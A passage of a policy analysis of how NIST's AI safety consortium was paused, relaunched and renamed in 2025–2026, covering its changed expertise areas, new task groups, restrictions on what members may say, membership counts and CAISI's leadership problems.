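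Smith's result on varieties of English is harder to dismiss as ideology than her result on images. A model that handles some customers' English less well is a worse product for them, whatever one thinks of diversity programmes. The image result is more open to dispute because someone has to decide what share of women would be correct. A supporter of the administration could argue that adjusting a model towards a chosen share is the kind of social engineering Trump objected to.

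Researchers can test a model for political slant and for poor service to speakers of a dialect in much the same way, by giving it matched prompts and comparing the answers. The amendment probably changed which differences NIST wanted members to look for more than how they would measure them.

Some critics were more worried about resources. Biometric Update cited reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and the AI Safety Institute had just lost its director. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, compared the administration's policy to a Trojan horse because its message of American leadership hid cuts to federal research. Whitford (2025) pointed out in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that political pressure on NIST was not new, although the agency had long guarded its apolitical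 reputation.

### New names and a long pause

The Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In March 2026, NIST listed CAISI's priorities as promoting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. CAISI had kept much of the institute's testing work and was still testing models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

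The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, 181 days after Trump ordered it. The plan contained over 90 recommendations, more than 25 of which named NIST. One of these was to convene "the NIST AI Consortium" to develop a new measurement science for AI. NIST adopted that name ten months later.

NIST never announced a suspension, and its later descriptions of the consortium's activity conflict. NIST (2026) described the research as "ongoing" in its notice of 29 May 2026. Two months later, it said in answers to members' questions that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. It also spoke of "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have stopped.

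Some of the consortium's work continued, or was at least published, after the change of government. The law firm King & Spalding mentioned a consortium workshop on how AI agents use tools in connection with a NIST text from August 2025, though the workshop may have taken place well before then. There is no known consortium output from the more than nine months between that text and the relaunch. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called the relaunch the first news of the consortium in some time and said that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a little too harsh, since NIST had reported on the December 2024 plenary, but an outsider would have had great difficulty following the work.

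Most likely, the contracts stayed in force but most joint research stopped at some point in 2025. By that winter, NIST was preparing the relaunch. It created the web page for new applications on 19 December 2025, and in March 2026 it told its advisory committee that a "re-envisioned" consortium was still to come.

### The relaunch

NIST renamed AISIC the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. The agency said some of the earlier work would continue, but the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology.

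When NIST described the consortium's purpose in May 2026, it kept much of its 2023 wording. It still wanted "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", but now to promote "the development and use of AI" instead of the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI".

NIST changed the list of expertise more, cutting it from 17 areas to 11 by October 2026. It dropped safety, responsible AI, fairness, trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. It added only security vulnerabilities, which could cover some of what red-teamers do.

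By then NIST had also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on the application page. Here the term is an official synonym for AI, though it usually refers to AI far more capable than people. NIST's *Super intelligence* attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The consortium was still called the NIST AI Consortium on the member list of 20 October.

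Six task groups replaced the five working groups of 2024:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft group works on standards for checking whether a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. A zero draft is a proposed standard that NIST develops with outside contributors, makes as thorough as possible and then hands to the private bodies that write standards.
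- The AI Documentation Cards group writes templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests.
- The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group helps build tools for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the evaluation programme NIST announced in 2024.
- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them by importance.
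- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group shares findings on measurement and evaluation in those fields.

The first three groups build on work NIST had already begun. By March 2026, NIST had published outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing and one on documenting data sets and models, and ARIA was almost two years old. No group's title matches those of the old groups on synthetic content and red-teaming, although BENGAL studies how susceptible models are to attack.

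BENGAL also shows that the new consortium is hard to judge by its vocabulary. The group has "bias" in its name, but the problems NIST lists for it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove misinformation, among other subjects, from its AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST seems to have kept the subject where intelligence analysts need it.

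NIST stopped accepting letters of interest from organisations wanting to join the consortium in January 2024, but it now accepts them continuously and expects to review them about twice a year, starting in June 2026, as MeriTalk reported. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply and screens all applicants before offering them a contract.

NIST was inconsistent about whether existing members had to accept the changes. In its press release, it said they "must sign" the amendment, but in the Federal Register notice that day it said they "may be asked" to. In practice, it sent drafts to every member with an active agreement.

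### What members may say

Under the amendment, a member may describe its role only in a fixed three-sentence statement. In the first sentence, the member says it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI. The second is a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product or service, and the third refers readers to the official notices. NIST has warned that it will "take appropriate action" against members that go beyond this statement.

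The model agreement of December 2023 let members publish their research separately only after the joint results had come out. The 2026 rule covers a different kind of speech, and a member can break it without revealing any results. In 2024, Albany, Rice and Illinois all publicly said what they hoped to contribute. If the original agreement limited such announcements in a similar way, the limit did little to prevent them.

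There is a reasonable case for a fixed statement, because a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its product, and the disclaimer addresses that. This is a weaker reason to restrict a university that wants to announce which task group its professors have joined. The requirement to clear opinion pieces with NIST could also discourage criticism. A researcher at a member university who objected to a change in the consortium, as Smith did in 2025, might have to show NIST the article before publishing it.

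NIST has also weakened its commitment to openness. In 2023 it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The 2026 application page has nearly the same sentence without those words. NIST now says it will give the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members.

There is no public sign that the consortium met or published anything between August and November 2026. This is only weak evidence that it was inactive, because under these rules the task groups could have met every month without outsiders knowing, and three or four months is a short time to produce a standard or a test.

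### Who is on the list

NIST's first member list, from February 2024, has 225 entries, and the list from 20 October 2026 has 190. Both lists contain duplicates. For example, Albany, Buffalo and Duquesne each appear twice on the later one. The table below counts each institution once and ignores name changes.

| | February 2024 | Still listed in October 2026 | No longer listed | Added | October 2026 |
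|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 36 | 28 | 8 | 13 | 41 |
| Other organisations | 186 | 104 | 82 | 42 | 146 |
| Total | 222 | 132 | 90 | 55 | 187 |

The totals could be off by one or two. On the later list, for instance, NIST put KPMG in brackets after Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, and the table treats this entry as Kaiser alone.

The consortium has shrunk by more than a third from its peak. NIST counted more than 290 members in December 2024, and there are now over 100 fewer. NIST has not explained the decline, and the lists do not include reasons for any organisation's absence.

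Of the original 36 universities, 78% are still listed, compared with 56% of the companies, nonprofits and public bodies. The eight no longer listed are American University, the Atlanta University Center Consortium, New York University, Pittsburgh, Princeton, Scripps College, Stanford and the University of Southern California. In 2024, the University of Southern California had named a leader for its participation.

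The 13 additions are Berkeley, George Washington, Genoa, Illinois, Mississippi, North Carolina at Charlotte, Northeastern, Pennsylvania, Queen Mary University of London, South Dakota, Texas at Austin, Virginia and Virginia Tech. Some or all of them may have joined before the relaunch. The consortium grew by dozens of members during 2024, and Illinois dates its own membership to February 2024.

The largest AI developers have mostly stayed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, and Elon Musk's xAI is on the second. Hugging Face, Databricks, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which all work on open models or tools for them, are only on the first.

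### CAISI in November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

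Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for AI companies. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

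These problems affect the consortium only indirectly. Members' contracts are with NIST, and at least three of the six task groups build on projects that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs (ARIA and the two zero drafts). The laboratory is separate from CAISI, and the Associated Press reported no similar trouble there.

The consortium is still connected to CAISI, and in March 2026 NIST listed its members among CAISI's partners. The Chemical and Biological Security group has the most to lose from a weaker connection, because CAISI runs the government's tests of what AI models can do in those fields. The group's members can still compare methods with one another, but they may have fewer CAISI results to work from and fewer CAISI specialists to use what they develop.
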